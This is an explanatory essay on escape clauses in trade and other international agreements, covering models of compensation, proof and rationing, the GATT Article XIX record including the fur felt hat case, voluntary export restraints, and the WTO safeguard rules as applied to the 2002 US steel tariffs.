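# Escape clauses in international agreements: compensation, justification and review

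## Why agreements allow escape, and how a price or a proof can limit it

An escape clause lets a party to an agreement temporarily suspend an obligation, under stated conditions, without leaving the agreement. Nearly all trade treaties contain one. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995, lets a government raise a tariff again when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. Several human rights treaties let a state restrict certain rights during a national emergency. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates let a country devalue its currency in case of "fundamental disequilibrium", a term economists never agreed on how to define. Some AI laws and some AI companies' safety commitments now contain similar clauses.

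A state that exits a treaty ends its obligations and stops being a party, while a state that uses an escape clause suspends its obligations but remains a party, and must comply in full again when the suspension ends. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, treats both as a kind of insurance that makes governments more willing to sign and to accept deep commitments. But governments may then use them whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Cooperation breaks down if the conditions for using them are too easy, but if the conditions are too onerous, states may refuse to sign, or sign and then openly violate the treaty when compliance suddenly becomes much harder.

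The people who draft an escape clause have to distinguish a party that has suffered a genuine shock from one that would simply rather not comply. A genuine shock is an unforeseen event, not of the party's own making, that makes compliance much harder than it expected. Using the clause without such a shock is opportunistic escape. Both kinds of party will claim to have suffered a shock, and their partners usually know too little about their domestic politics to check.

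### Uncertainty about future costs

The best-known account of why governments want an escape clause is Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). It models two identical countries that trade with each other repeatedly. In each round, an event such as a fall in world prices, a new technology or a political realignment changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Each government knows the pressure it currently faces but not what the pressure will be in later rounds, at home or abroad.

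Without an escape clause, a tariff agreement between two countries is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each government gains by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its tariff low, but both are worse off if both raise tariffs. Both hold back because one violation would end cooperation for good. This threat works until, in some round, the pressure at home outweighs the value of all future cooperation. The government then breaks the agreement, and both countries lose it permanently, even though the pressure may have lasted only a year.

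An escape clause also lets the government raise its tariff, pay a cost *k*, and return to compliance in the next round. Let *B* be its gain from raising the tariff, and *K* the cost at which it would be indifferent between paying to stay in good standing and leaving the agreement permanently. If *k* is no higher than *K*, the government complies when *B* is smaller than *k*, and escapes and pays when *B* is larger. If *k* is higher than *K*, it complies unless *B* is also higher than *K*, in which case it leaves.

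A clause with a very low *k* permits escape in almost every round, so the agreement achieves little. A clause with *k* above *K* has no effect, because the first severe shock ends the agreement anyway. Rosendorff and Milner prove that a cost between these extremes exists, and that an agreement with such a clause is at least as good for both countries as one without it. A government pays without being forced to, because paying preserves its standing. An international body only has to check the payment and inform the other parties.

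Arms control is harder to explain, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons contain no clause for temporary suspension, though some allow withdrawal after notice. Rosendorff and Milner infer that leaders face fewer domestic surprises over arms control, partly because the military often takes part in the negotiations. But they did not measure those surprises, and it would explain the missing clauses equally well that a state can lower a tariff again after a bad year, while missiles it builds during a suspension are still there when the suspension ends.

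*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers an agreement with two tariff ceilings, a low one for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. Only the government itself can observe how much political pressure it is under. If it can use the higher ceiling without penalty, it can claim exceptional pressure every time, and the low ceiling never constrains it. The two ceilings then do no better than a single ceiling. The escape clause can have value only if invoking it leaves governments that do not need it worse off.

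Drafters mainly limit escape by charging a price for it, requiring proof of a shock, capping how long it lasts, or rationing how often a party may use it.

### What a price does

In trade, the price is usually compensation, which means new concessions (commitments, usually tariff ceilings) that the escaping party gives to those it harms. If the parties cannot agree on compensation, the harmed parties may suspend concessions of equivalent value, which is called rebalancing or retaliation.

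An example shows how the level of the price matters. Escape is worth 10 to the party that invokes the clause after a genuine shock, and 4 when that party faces an ordinary temptation. Its partners lose 6 in either case. Escape therefore leaves the parties 4 better off in total after a genuine shock, but 2 worse off after a temptation.

| Price | Genuine shock (escape worth 10) | Ordinary temptation (escape worth 4) |
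|---|---|---|
| 3 | Escapes and keeps 7 | Escapes and keeps 1 |
| 6 | Escapes and keeps 4 | Complies, since escape would lose it 2 |
| 12 | Does not use the clause, since escape would lose it 2 | Complies |

At a price of 3, everyone escapes, and the partners receive only 3 for each loss of 6. At 12, nobody uses the clause, so a party in real trouble either bears the full cost of compliance or breaks the agreement, which is the breakdown in Rosendorff and Milner's model. At any price *p* with 4 < *p* < 10, only a party in real trouble uses the clause.

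*The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* (Schwartz and Sykes, 2002) justifies choosing 6 from that range with efficient breach, an idea from contract law. A party that must pay exactly what its partners lose will escape only when it gains more than they lose. Negotiators then need to know only the partners' loss, not the invoking party's gain. The weakness is that a tribunal may measure the loss incorrectly. Valuing it at 3 instead of 6 would allow escape in the case of mere temptation, while valuing it at 12 would prevent escape even in the genuine case.

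The same paper explains why trade law sets a price for escape instead of requiring the partners' consent. A WTO concession extends to every member, and there were 144 members when the paper was written. If dozens of governments had to agree, each could hold out for a bigger share of the escaping party's gain, and the talks might never finish.

Beshkar, in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, argues for a price below the partners' full loss. Governments rarely compensate each other in cash. They usually retaliate with tariffs of their own, which is wasteful, so an agreement should call for the least retaliation that still deters a false claim. In the example, that means a price just above 4. Beshkar disagrees with Schwartz and Sykes because of this waste. If the payment were a pure transfer, charging 6 would do no harm. Bagwell and Staiger show that sufficiently patient governments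 could reach fully efficient tariffs by using cash payments that rise with the pressure a government claims to be under. Neither the GATT nor the WTO has ever required such payments.

### Proof before an outside body

An agreement can also require a party to prove that it has suffered a shock. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model this as costly state verification, in which the facts are private but an investigation can establish them at a cost. A government may set any tariff up to a cap, but to exceed the cap it must pay for an investigation that reveals how much pressure it is under. The model assumes that the investigation is always accurate, so a government that made a false claim would pay for the investigation and get nothing.

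Suppose that proof costs 2 in the example above. A party with a genuine shock keeps 8, and the parties together gain 2. That party would spend up to 10 on proof, but anything over 4 would leave the parties worse off overall. Beshkar and Bond find the same conflict between private and joint interests in their model, where the best agreement permits escape less often than the invoking government would like, because that government ignores its partners' losses.

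They also find that freedom below the cap and escape above it are substitutes, so the cap can be tighter when proof costs less. In practice, governments rely far more on the freedom below the cap. In Beshkar and Bond's data on 106 WTO members, applied tariffs in 2007 were below the cap for 54 percent of product lines. Safeguard investigations, which precede a temporary import restriction under Article XIX and the later WTO agreement on safeguards, covered about 0.4 percent of lines between 1995 and 2010.

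Real reviewers make mistakes, and they often rule only after the measure has been in force for some time. Beshkar accounts for the mistakes by modelling an arbitrator who is right more often than not. Even an imperfect ruling is useful, because a government under real pressure is more likely to win than one that is pretending, so the prospect of losing deters the pretender more. As the arbitrator becomes more accurate, the best agreement has lower normal tariffs and allows a larger escape without penalty if the ruling is favourable.

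Replacing the price in the example with a later review shows how large the sanction must be. The reviewer rejects half of false claims and one in ten true claims. The party keeps its gain while the review runs and pays a penalty *F* if it loses.

- A false claim is worth 4 − 0.5*F* on average, which is negative once *F* exceeds 8.
- A true claim is worth 10 − 0.1*F* on average, which stays positive as long as *F* is below 100.

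Any penalty between 8 and 100 therefore deters escape under temptation but still allows it after a shock. A penalty of 4, which takes back the gain, would not be enough, because a party that loses only half its false cases would still come out 2 ahead on average. If review were fast enough to halt the measure before it yielded anything, a penalty just above 4 would do. A penalty near the bottom of the range is better for honest parties, who sometimes lose their cases too. A penalty of 10 reduces their average gain by 1, while a penalty of 90 reduces it by 9, nearly all of what escape was worth.

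If the temptation rises from 4 to 15, a price must exceed 15 to deter it but stay below 10 to allow escape in a genuine shock, so no price works. Review can still separate the two cases. A false claim is now worth 15 − 0.5*F*, so the penalty *F* must exceed 30 to deter it, while a true claim remains worthwhile for penalties up to 100. Review works here because a false claimant incurs the penalty five times as often as a true one. At those error rates, it can separate the cases until the temptation is worth five times as much as the shock, or 50. If the reviewer rejected true and false claims equally often, review would separate them no better than a price.

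By the logic of efficient breach, the parties should not try to stop a temptation worth 15. The gain exceeds the 6 that the partners lose, so the tempted party should pay the 6 and escape. That conclusion may not hold if the 6 omits something important, such as a harm that no tribunal can value or the damage to other parties' trust in the agreement. It may also not hold if the gain of 15 is exactly the advantage over rivals that the agreement was meant to rule out. In these cases the parties need to distinguish between reasons for escaping, which a price does not do because it separates parties only by how much they want to escape.

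The penalty also has to be one that the losing party will pay. Rosendorff and Milner's threshold applies here. If a party values its future in the agreement at 20, it will leave before it pays 30, so the most it can lose is 20. A false claim is then worth 15 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so review fails to deter it.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, whose work Helfer summarises, found that trade law has moved over the decades from requiring compensation for escape towards requiring proof that it is justified. Schwartz and Sykes read the WTO's partial exemption from compensation as a judgement that stronger dispute settlement could control abuse by itself. Bagwell and Staiger are more cautious and leave open whether legal investigation can replace compensation.

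### Limits on how long and how often

A time limit caps the gain from a single escape, but it does not by itself separate true claims from false ones, because a free escape is worth taking however short it is. It is useful against temptations that last. Suppose a genuine shock makes escape worth 10 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a temptation makes it worth 4 in every year that the measure stays in force. Over five years the temptation adds up to 20, so any single payment large enough to deter it would also deter escape in the genuine case. A one-year limit reduces the temptation to 4, and the price of 6 again deters the false claim but not the true one.

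Rationing limits how often a party may use the escape clause. In the version that Bagwell and Staiger study, a government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next, and the WTO has a comparable waiting period between safeguards. A government that makes a false claim may therefore be unable to use the clause when a real shock arrives.

A party can lose little by using the clause without a genuine need. Suppose, as before, that using it is worth 10 in a genuine shock and 4 in a temptation. Suppose also that a genuine shock arrives one year in ten on average, and that each use bars the party from the clause for the next seven years. A party that uses the clause only for genuine shocks does so about once every 17 years, because it is barred for seven years and then waits ten on average for a shock. It gains 10 each time, or roughly 0.59 a year. If it uses the clause for a temptation,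 it gains 4 but gives up seven years at 0.59, or about 4.1, so it is slightly better off holding back. With a six-year bar it would give up only 3.75, and it would use the clause. The calculation also assumes that the party values later years as much as the present one, and a government facing an election probably values them less.

Bagwell and Staiger prove that rationing can improve on a single fixed ceiling when governments are patient. The proof covers a small step above the normal ceiling and assumes that every level of political pressure is about equally likely. Like a price, rationing can fail to stop a large temptation. The future escapes that a party gives up by using the clause are always worth less than the single shock of 10 for which it would save the clause, so a party facing a temptation of 15 still uses it. A party that suffers two genuine shocks in quick succession also gets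 no relief from the second.

### When another exit costs nothing

An agreement might also have a second provision that lets a party take the same measure without payment or review. If the price of using the escape clause is again 6, a party with a genuine shock keeps 4 under the clause and 10 under the free provision. A party with a temptation worth 4 would have complied if the clause were the only way out, but it can now use the free provision and keep 4. Both parties use the free provision, and each time their partners lose 6 and receive no compensation.

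Relabelling means justifying a measure under a different rule because that rule carries a lower price or a weaker review. If the escape clause has a price of 6 and a second exit has a price of 0, nobody uses the clause, so raising its price to 9 or making the penalty after review harsher has no effect. The real price of escape is the price of the cheapest exit available, which here is 0. If the second exit had a price of 5, the real price would be 5, and the agreement would still separate the shock from the temptation.

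American trade law offered firms a choice of this sort. An industry seeking protection from imports could petition under the domestic escape clause, Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, or it could file an antidumping or countervailing duty complaint. An antidumping complaint alleges that foreign firms sell below fair value, and a countervailing duty complaint alleges that a foreign government subsidises them. Only the escape clause gave exporting countries a right to compensation or retaliation. According to figures that Rosendorff and Milner take from the economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, escape clause petitions never averaged more than eleven a year and had fallen to less than one a year by the early 1990s. Antidumping and countervailing duty cases reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

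Hansen and Prusa argue that firms filed where they were more likely to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clause petitions failed more often because granting one cost the government more. The escape clause also required firms to meet the highest standard of injury. The filings show that firms chose the easier route, but not how much of that choice was due to this higher cost.

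## Emergency tariffs under the GATT, 1947 to 1994

Article XIX of the GATT limited escape by requiring both compensation and justification. It was modeled on a clause in the 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico, which the United States had wanted in case a tariff cut let in more imports than expected. Bown and Crowley (2005), in *Safeguards*, count 150 invocations of the article between 1947 and 1994. Other governments rarely challenged the justifications offered, and after the 1960s they rarely obtained compensation.

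### What Article XIX required

The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of its legal index to the GATT, reproduces the text along with its drafting history. A government could suspend a tariff concession if four conditions held:

- Imports of the product had increased, either absolutely or relative to domestic production.
- The increase resulted from unforeseen developments.
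- It also resulted from an obligation under the GATT, usually the concession itself.
- The imports caused or threatened serious injury to domestic producers of the same or directly competing goods.

The suspension could cover only that product, and could go only as far and last only as long as necessary to prevent or repair the injury.

A government planning an emergency tariff had to give written notice as far ahead as practicable and consult the members with a substantial interest in exporting the product. In "critical circumstances" it could impose the tariff first and consult immediately afterwards, and governments often did. If the consultations produced no agreement, it could still impose or keep the tariff. The harmed exporting members then had ninety days to suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" in return. Their suspension took effect thirty days after written notice unless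 the GATT's members collectively disapproved, which they never did.

Article XIX does not use the word "compensation", but governments imposing emergency tariffs offered it so that the affected exporting countries would agree not to retaliate. The two sides often agreed to extend the ninety-day limit for retaliation, so that it remained possible while they bargained.

Article XIX set no fixed time limit on emergency measures. At the 1946 London conference on the draft, one delegate said that measures would normally be short but did not have to be. A Canadian surtax on fresh cherries in 1973 lasted five weeks. Australia's restrictions on used four-wheel-drive vehicles lasted from 1967 to 1989.

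### The fur felt hat case

The first use of the GATT escape clause led to a ruling on how much a government had to prove. In 1947 the United States lowered its duties on women's fur felt hats and on hat bodies, the felt forms that hatters shape into hats. Imports rose substantially between 1948 and 1950 as fashions changed, and on 1 December 1950 the United States withdrew the concession.

Czechoslovakia, one of the exporters, complained in a submission that the GATT circulated as *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with Regard to Article XIX*. It argued that a government had to prove an emergency, not simply announce one. It also argued that because tariff cuts were meant to increase imports, a rise in imports could not itself count as unforeseen. Even after the cut, the US duties were 47.5 to 55 percent, compared with 25 percent in Britain and 15 percent in Sweden. Czechoslovakia concluded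 that an industry struggling despite such duties could not blame the concession.

The GATT's members appointed a working party of eight governments, including the two disputants and two other exporters, France and Italy. It first had to settle who could judge whether a government had met the conditions for using the escape clause. The United States held that the government using the clause decided this for itself. The others disagreed, as their Belgian chairman explained at the meeting reported in the GATT's *Summary Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1951). They held that a government using the clause had to respect its terms, and that the GATT's members could collectively judge whether it had.

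The same disagreement arose over the word "unforeseen". The United States considered it sufficient that its negotiators had not foreseen the surge. The State Department's 1951 *Position Paper for the United States Delegation to the Sixth Session* describes a further argument that the delegation had in mind but did not develop: no government would grant a concession that it expected to cause serious injury, so any serious injury must be unforeseen. On that reading, the condition would exclude nothing. The neutral members instead adopted an objective test, under which a development was unforeseen if it came after the negotiations and the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

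The working party then applied this test generously. It agreed that a new hat style was not in itself unforeseen, because styles change, but accepted that US officials could not have predicted in 1947 how much this particular change would affect competition. The Czechoslovak delegate said he could not understand the logic. His objection had merit, because almost any surge large enough to hurt an industry will be larger than somebody predicted.

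The evidence of injury was mixed. US production fell in 1949 and the first half of 1950 compared with 1948. Employment also fell among felt workers, whose age, specialised skills and concentration in a few towns made it hard for them to find other jobs. But production had never dropped below its 1947 level. Corse, the acting chairman of the US delegation, cabled Washington that the neutral members also had doubts, for instance about how much of the decline was due to the fashion for going hatless.

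The working party found that the data did not "point convincingly in either direction". It gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt" and ruled that Czechoslovakia had failed to show that there was no serious injury. It also considered it impossible to calculate in advance the level of duty the industry needed.

Czechoslovakia had asked for the invoking government to prove its case, but the ruling required the complainant to disprove it. This is hard for a foreign government to do, and the working party admitted that, unlike US officials, it could not question witnesses from the hat-making areas. A reviewer who rejects a claim only when the complainant can disprove it will let most false claims through. Article XIX also set no extra penalty for false claims, which risked only the same retaliation as true ones. Based on the calculation in the previous section, such a review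 does very little to deter false claims.

Several governments saw the danger when they met to adopt the report in October 1951. The Dutch delegate thought falling employment had been the main US motive, and that governments would study the precedent in the next recession. The Danish delegate worried that the report left countries free to protect uneconomic industries with high tariffs. The State Department had found the report "much less critical than had been anticipated".

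France and Italy accepted the report, and they also accepted compensation in the form of new US concessions, which they negotiated at the Torquay tariff conference of 1950–51. Czechoslovakia contested the proof and lost its case. It apparently received no compensation, as the WTO's records list none. The State Department had advised the US delegation to delay the hat debate until the members had considered a US request for release from its GATT obligations towards Czechoslovakia. The members granted the release in September 1951, the month before they adopted the report.

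The working party had stressed that the measure should be temporary, and the US president asked the Tariff Commission to consider restoring the concession, but it was not restored. According to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*, the measure ended in June 1956 with a renegotiation under Article XXVIII, which lets a member change a concession permanently. Eight of the nineteen Article XIX actions that began in the 1950s ended this way, with a lasting change in the government's commitments.

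### The record of compensation and retaliation

The WTO chapter ends with a table of all 150 notified actions. The figures below count each action in the decade when it began.

| Period | Actions | Compensation paid or offered | Retaliation taken or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| 1960s | 35 | 8 | 3 |
| 1970s | 47 | 1 | 4 |
| 1980s | 37 | 1 | 4 |
| 1990–94 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Compensation accompanied about half the actions of the 1950s, a quarter of those of the 1960s and almost none after that. It could be modest. When Canada restricted potato imports in 1968, it compensated the United States by bringing forward a promised cut in its duty on cranberries.

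Pelc writes in *Seeking Escape* (2009) that compensation was common in the 1950s, while Bown and Crowley place it in the 1960s and 1970s. The table supports Pelc, though the accounts may disagree partly because they use different dates. Some compensation came years after the measure. The United States restricted safety pins in 1957 and compensated Germany and Britain in January 1962, and in 1966 it cut tariffs to compensate for a 1952 measure on dried figs. Counting by date of compensation therefore makes the 1960s look at least as active as the 1950s. It adds little to the count for the 1970s, when governments compensated only a handful of times, mostly for measures from the 1960s.

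Bown and Crowley find eleven cases in which a harmed party retaliated or formally sought to. The table has thirteen such entries, probably because the European Economic Community (EEC) twice answered two measures together, once for US duties on glass and carpets in 1962 and once for Australian restrictions on footwear and cars in 1982. Seven of the thirteen entries list only a proposal to retaliate.

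These figures understate the effect of retaliation if the threat alone kept governments from invoking the clause, as many economists believe it did. But not every exporter could make a credible threat. A 1984 report to the GATT's members acknowledged that some could use the right to retaliate more effectively than others. The EEC accounts for nine of the thirteen entries. Japan appears among the affected exporters in more than thirty actions but never retaliated.

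The parties also disagreed on how to calculate an equivalent response. In 1982 the EEC claimed redress for seven years of Australian restrictions on cars. Australia replied that the EEC had measured its losses against a single untypical year, and that EEC car exports to Australia had grown when measured against a normal baseline. In 1985 the EEC estimated its losses from a Canadian measure on footwear at about 58 million Canadian dollars and proposed steps including a one-year ban on Canadian footwear. Canada rejected both the estimate and the ban. Under the GATT, the harmed party made its own calculation, and the members never overruled one.

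The reasons for the decline in compensation are less certain. Bown and Crowley point out that as tariffs fell and more goods traded freely, governments had fewer concessions left to offer. The GATT secretariat noted that compensation usually accompanied tariff increases, and governments were moving to quotas and other non-tariff measures. These measures rose from 20 percent of actions in the 1950s to 70 percent in the 1970s. But tariffs recovered to about half of all actions between 1980 and 1987 and compensation did not, so the shift to non-tariff measures can explain only part of the decline.

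### Voluntary export restraints

Governments could also use a "voluntary" export restraint, in which an importing government asked an exporting country to limit its own sales. This was easier than using Article XIX because the importing government usually did not have to invoke the article, prove an injury or offer a concession. Exporters sometimes agreed under pressure, but they also profited from the restraint.

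Suppose a country imports 100 radios at a price of 10, and each costs 9 to make. Cutting imports to 80 would raise the price there to 12. If the government uses a tariff of 2 per radio to do this, it collects 160 in revenue, and the exporters earn 1 on each of 80 radios, or 80 in total, down from 100. If the exporters limit their own sales to 80 instead, they keep the full 12 and earn 3 on each radio, or 240 in total. Domestic producers get the same protection and buyers pay the same higher price either way, but under the exporters' limit the 160, which economists call the quota rent, goes to foreign firms instead of the importing country's treasury.

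One of the best-known examples is the limit on Japanese car exports that the United States and Japan arranged in 1981. The economist Pinelopi Goldberg, whom Bown and Crowley cite, estimated that it raised the price of Japanese cars in the United States by 14 percent in both 1983 and 1984. The Japanese firms could keep the extra money on the cars they still sold.

This was a form of compensation, but American car buyers paid it. The US government gave up only the revenue that a tariff would have raised. It did not have to lower another tariff, which would have angered a different domestic industry, or expose American exporters to retaliation. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the penalty for using an escape clause deters a government because that government bears it. Here most of the cost fell on consumers, who would have paid the same higher prices under a tariff, so the payment gave the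 government little reason not to restrict imports.

Governments also wanted to avoid acting against all suppliers of a product, including those that had caused no problem, as most GATT members understood Article XIX to require. In 1977 the EEC invoked the article against portable television sets from Korea alone, to protect the British market. Many members objected when they discussed the measure the following March, and the EEC withdrew it in June 1979, when a Korean export restraint replaced it. Export restraints also replaced Article XIX measures on cheese imports into Spain in 1980 and on Korean stoneware in France and Britain in 1983.

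A government that used Article XIX could not single out suppliers, and this increased its risk of retaliation. If it mainly wanted to limit goods from Japan or Korea, it had to restrict European and American goods too, and the EEC and the United States were among the few members that did retaliate. A restraint agreed with Japan or Korea alone removed that risk. It is therefore unclear from the record how many governments chose restraints to avoid compensation or retaliation and how many chose them to target particular suppliers.

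The restraints were probably illegal. The GATT's director-general wrote in 1984 that they were "clearly contrary" to its rules, and fell outside the agreement only because no government had formally brought them for examination. Bown and Crowley describe the rules as less explicit. The governments best placed to complain had agreed to the restraints. Consumers could not bring a case, and other countries could suffer when the restraints diverted trade.

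There is no complete count of these deals to compare with the 150 notified actions. *Safeguards in the Western Hemispheric Free Trade Area* (Cassing, 1993) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that the share of US imports under some kind of restraint, often a voluntary one, rose from an eighth to a quarter during the 1980s. But export restraints were already in use in the late 1950s, when governments still regularly provided compensation. In March 1958, for example, the US president postponed a decision on stainless steel cutlery to see whether Japan's own export limits would solve the problem, and imposed a safeguard only in November 1959.

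### Did proof replace payment?

According to Pelc, instead of offering compensation, governments came to prove that the shock was severe and came from outside. His later book, *Making and bending international rules*, examines other kinds of treaties, including those on human rights, and shows that their designers found similar ways to allow flexibility without abuse.

The first half of the argument is consistent with the table, but the second half fits what negotiators wanted better than what governments did before 1995. In 1982 and again in 1986, the GATT's members called for a new safeguards agreement with objective criteria for serious injury. But compensation had almost disappeared by the 1970s, and there is little sign that members demanded better proof in its place. The table lists a formal dispute for only two of the 150 cases, one of which is the hat case. In the other, Hong Kong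 challenged Norwegian textile quotas. A panel ruled against Norway in 1980 because it had given quota shares to six other exporters and none to Hong Kong, a ground unrelated to whether Norway's industry was in trouble.

Other evidence suggests that the standard was loose. According to a 1979 GATT document quoted by Cassing, many invocations "patently fell far short of the requirements of the article". A European trade official told the legal scholar John Jackson that "we can always find 'injury' whenever we need to for political purposes". Between 1989 and 1991, the groups that examined new members such as Costa Rica and Tunisia generally did not object if a country had no safeguard law or had one without a serious injury test. The new members did, however, generally promise to follow Article XIX.

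National law could be stricter. Bown and Crowley cite the economist Robert Baldwin, who concluded that the narrow definition of injury in a 1962 US trade act made it almost impossible for American firms to obtain a safeguard. Consistent with this, the table shows fourteen US Article XIX actions up to June 1962 and no more until February 1970. A demanding standard of proof can therefore stop governments from invoking an escape clause, as Pelc's argument requires, but it does not necessarily stop protection. In the same years, the United States and other importers could limit cotton textile imports under a separate international arrangement, which GATT members had negotiated in 1961 after failing to agree on a general answer to sudden import surges.

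In the two decades before 1995, compensation moved outside the agreement more than it gave way to proof, and exporters received it through higher prices. The WTO's ban on export restraints in 1995 ended this form of compensation and made it possible to see whether requiring proof could limit the use of escape clauses without it.

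## The WTO safeguard rules and the US steel tariffs of 2002

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* has banned voluntary export restraints since January 1995. A government that meets the agreement's conditions can now impose emergency tariffs or other import restrictions for up to three years without compensating exporters or facing retaliation. In exchange, it must investigate first, publish its reasons and limit how long the restrictions last.

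Under the ban, an importing government may not ask for a restraint, an exporting government may not adopt one, and neither may encourage companies to arrange one privately. Governments had four years to phase out existing restraints, except that each importing member could keep one until the end of 1999. The European Communities used this exception for Japanese cars. A footnote allows the exporting country to administer a safeguard quota itself if both sides agree. Its firms could then keep the quota rent, as they did under a voluntary restraint, but the quota still requires an investigation and is subject to the time limits.

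The importing government now has to justify a safeguard before imposing it. Its investigating authority must give public notice, hear importers and exporters, and publish a report. The authority must show a "significant overall impairment" in the domestic industry's position, using evidence such as imports, sales, output, profits and jobs, and must not attribute to imports any injury that has other causes. If delay would cause lasting damage, the government can impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days during the investigation, but it should refund the tariff if the authority finds no injury.

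A safeguard can last up to four years at first. The government can extend it to up to eight years in total if the injury would otherwise continue and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. Developing countries can add two more years. Any measure planned to last over a year must become less restrictive at regular intervals. After a safeguard ends, the government must wait as long as it lasted, or two years if that is longer, before using another on the same product. The wait is shorter for measures of 180 days or less.

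The government must notify the Committee on Safeguards, which is open to every WTO member, when it opens an investigation, finds injury, or decides to impose or extend a measure. If an affected member asks, the committee can determine whether the government followed the required procedure. Complaints about the substance of a measure go to the WTO's dispute panels.

### Article 8 and the three years without retaliation

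Article 8 keeps the basic procedure of Article XIX. Governments first negotiate compensation, and if 30 days of consultations produce no agreement, the affected exporting countries can retaliate to an equivalent degree. The government invoking the escape clause can now ask the Committee on Safeguards to check whether the proposed retaliation is equivalent to the harm.

The third paragraph of the article removes the right to retaliate during the first three years of a measure, provided that the measure was taken in response to an absolute increase in imports and conforms to the agreement.

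The first condition excludes some lawful safeguards. Suppose imports of a product fall from 100 tonnes to 90 while domestic output falls from 400 tonnes to 300. Imports have risen from 25 to 30 percent of domestic output, which is enough to justify a safeguard, but they have not risen in absolute terms. The exporters can therefore retaliate within months. Where imports have risen absolutely, exporters cannot retaliate against a lawful safeguard for its first three years, and Bown and Crowley conclude that governments rarely have to offer compensation in practice.

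Under the second condition, a government that breaks the rules loses its exemption from retaliation, so keeping the exemption depends on justifying the measure. But Article 8 does not specify who decides whether a measure conforms, or whether exporting countries must wait for that decision before they retaliate.

The table applies the rules to the US steel tariffs, which took effect on 20 March 2002. The United States planned to keep them for three years, so the later dates show what the rules would have required if it had kept them longer.

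| Date | What the escaping state owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Notice of the investigation and its findings, with evidence | Committee on Safeguards |
| Before 20 March 2002 | Consultations and an attempt to agree on compensation | Main exporting countries |
| By 18 June 2002 | Acceptance of equivalent retaliation, if the three-year exemption does not apply | Affected exporters |
| At regular intervals | Gradual relaxation of the measure | All exporters it covers |
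| From 20 March 2005 | Compensation or acceptance of retaliation, even if the measure is lawful | Affected exporters |
| 20 March 2006 | An end to the measure, or evidence for an extension and new consultations | Committee on Safeguards and exporters |
| 20 March 2010 | A final end to the measure | All exporters |
| Until 20 March 2018 | No new safeguard on the same product, if the first lasted eight years | All exporters |

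The date of 18 June 2002 comes from the 90-day limit on retaliation, which the agreement kept from Article XIX. An exporter that waited out the three-year exemption would miss this deadline, so within the 90 days the European Union gave notice of duties that would mostly begin later.

### The steel tariffs and the European list

When President George W. Bush announced the tariffs on 5 March 2002, steel prices were at 20-year lows, more than 30 American steelmakers had filed for bankruptcy, and the industry had lost nearly 50,000 jobs in three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Bush Was Pressed*. It was less clear that imports were responsible. In a statement reproduced by IATP, a US policy institute, the EU pointed out that the value of US steel imports had fallen by more than 23 percent the year before, though lower prices may explain part of that fall.

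The tariffs ranged from 8 to 30 percent on ten categories of steel. They exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free trade agreements with the United States. They were to last three years, so they would expire just as the exemption from retaliation ran out. If the tariffs were lawful and imports had risen in absolute terms, other countries would never gain the right to retaliate against them.

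The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2002) put the affected European exports at no less than €2,407 million a year, on which the United States would collect €626 million in duties. The EU defined equivalence by that second figure, so that its own additional duties would collect no more than €626 million. It divided them into two lists:

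- The short list put duties of 100 percent on goods such as citrus fruit, rice, T-shirts, bed linen and stainless steel. These duties were worth €377 million and would start on 18 June 2002.
- The long list put duties of 8 to 30 percent on a wider range, including fruit juice, shoes and yachts. It would replace the short list on 20 March 2005, or on the fifth day after a WTO ruling against the tariffs if that came earlier.

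The calculation probably understated the harm the short list would do. At a rate of 100 percent, duties of €377 million imply about €377 million of trade. A duty that high would stop much of this trade, so it would collect far less than that in revenue, but American exporters would still lose the sales.

### Did retaliation have to wait?

The EU justified the short list by arguing that imports of some flat steel products had not increased absolutely, so the three-year exemption did not cover them, but it never tested this argument. In the summer of 2002 the Commission recommended postponing a decision until 30 September. Just Food reported that the Commission welcomed US concessions but wanted many more steel products excluded from the tariffs. A few days before the deadline, it asked member states to hold back again, according to Agence Europe's *Commission is not yet proposing to trigger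 retaliatory measures* (2002). The threat had at least won some exclusions, which reduced the harm to European exporters much as compensation would have.

The long list raised a different legal question, whether the EU needed WTO permission to retaliate. In an ordinary WTO dispute, a complainant that wins must give the losing government a reasonable time to comply and then ask for permission to retaliate. *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, a note from the American Society of International Law, predicted that the complainants would seek that permission. The EU instead relied on Article 8, which requires notice but no further authorization. It read the article to mean that a ruling against the tariffs would end the three-year exemption from retaliation at once. A legal commentary, *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* (2022), describes a natural tension between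 Article 8 and the dispute procedure.

The difference mattered a great deal to Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House had assumed that trading partners could not retaliate for about 36 months, by which time both the tariffs and the 2004 election would be over. Past disputes supported that assumption. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counted only two cases of authorized retaliation in more than 400 GATT and WTO disputes.

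### The ruling of November 2003

The EU, Japan, Korea, China, Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Brazil challenged the tariffs. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and on 10 November the Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, upheld most of the panel's conclusions. The WTO's *US – Steel Safeguards* summarises the main findings.

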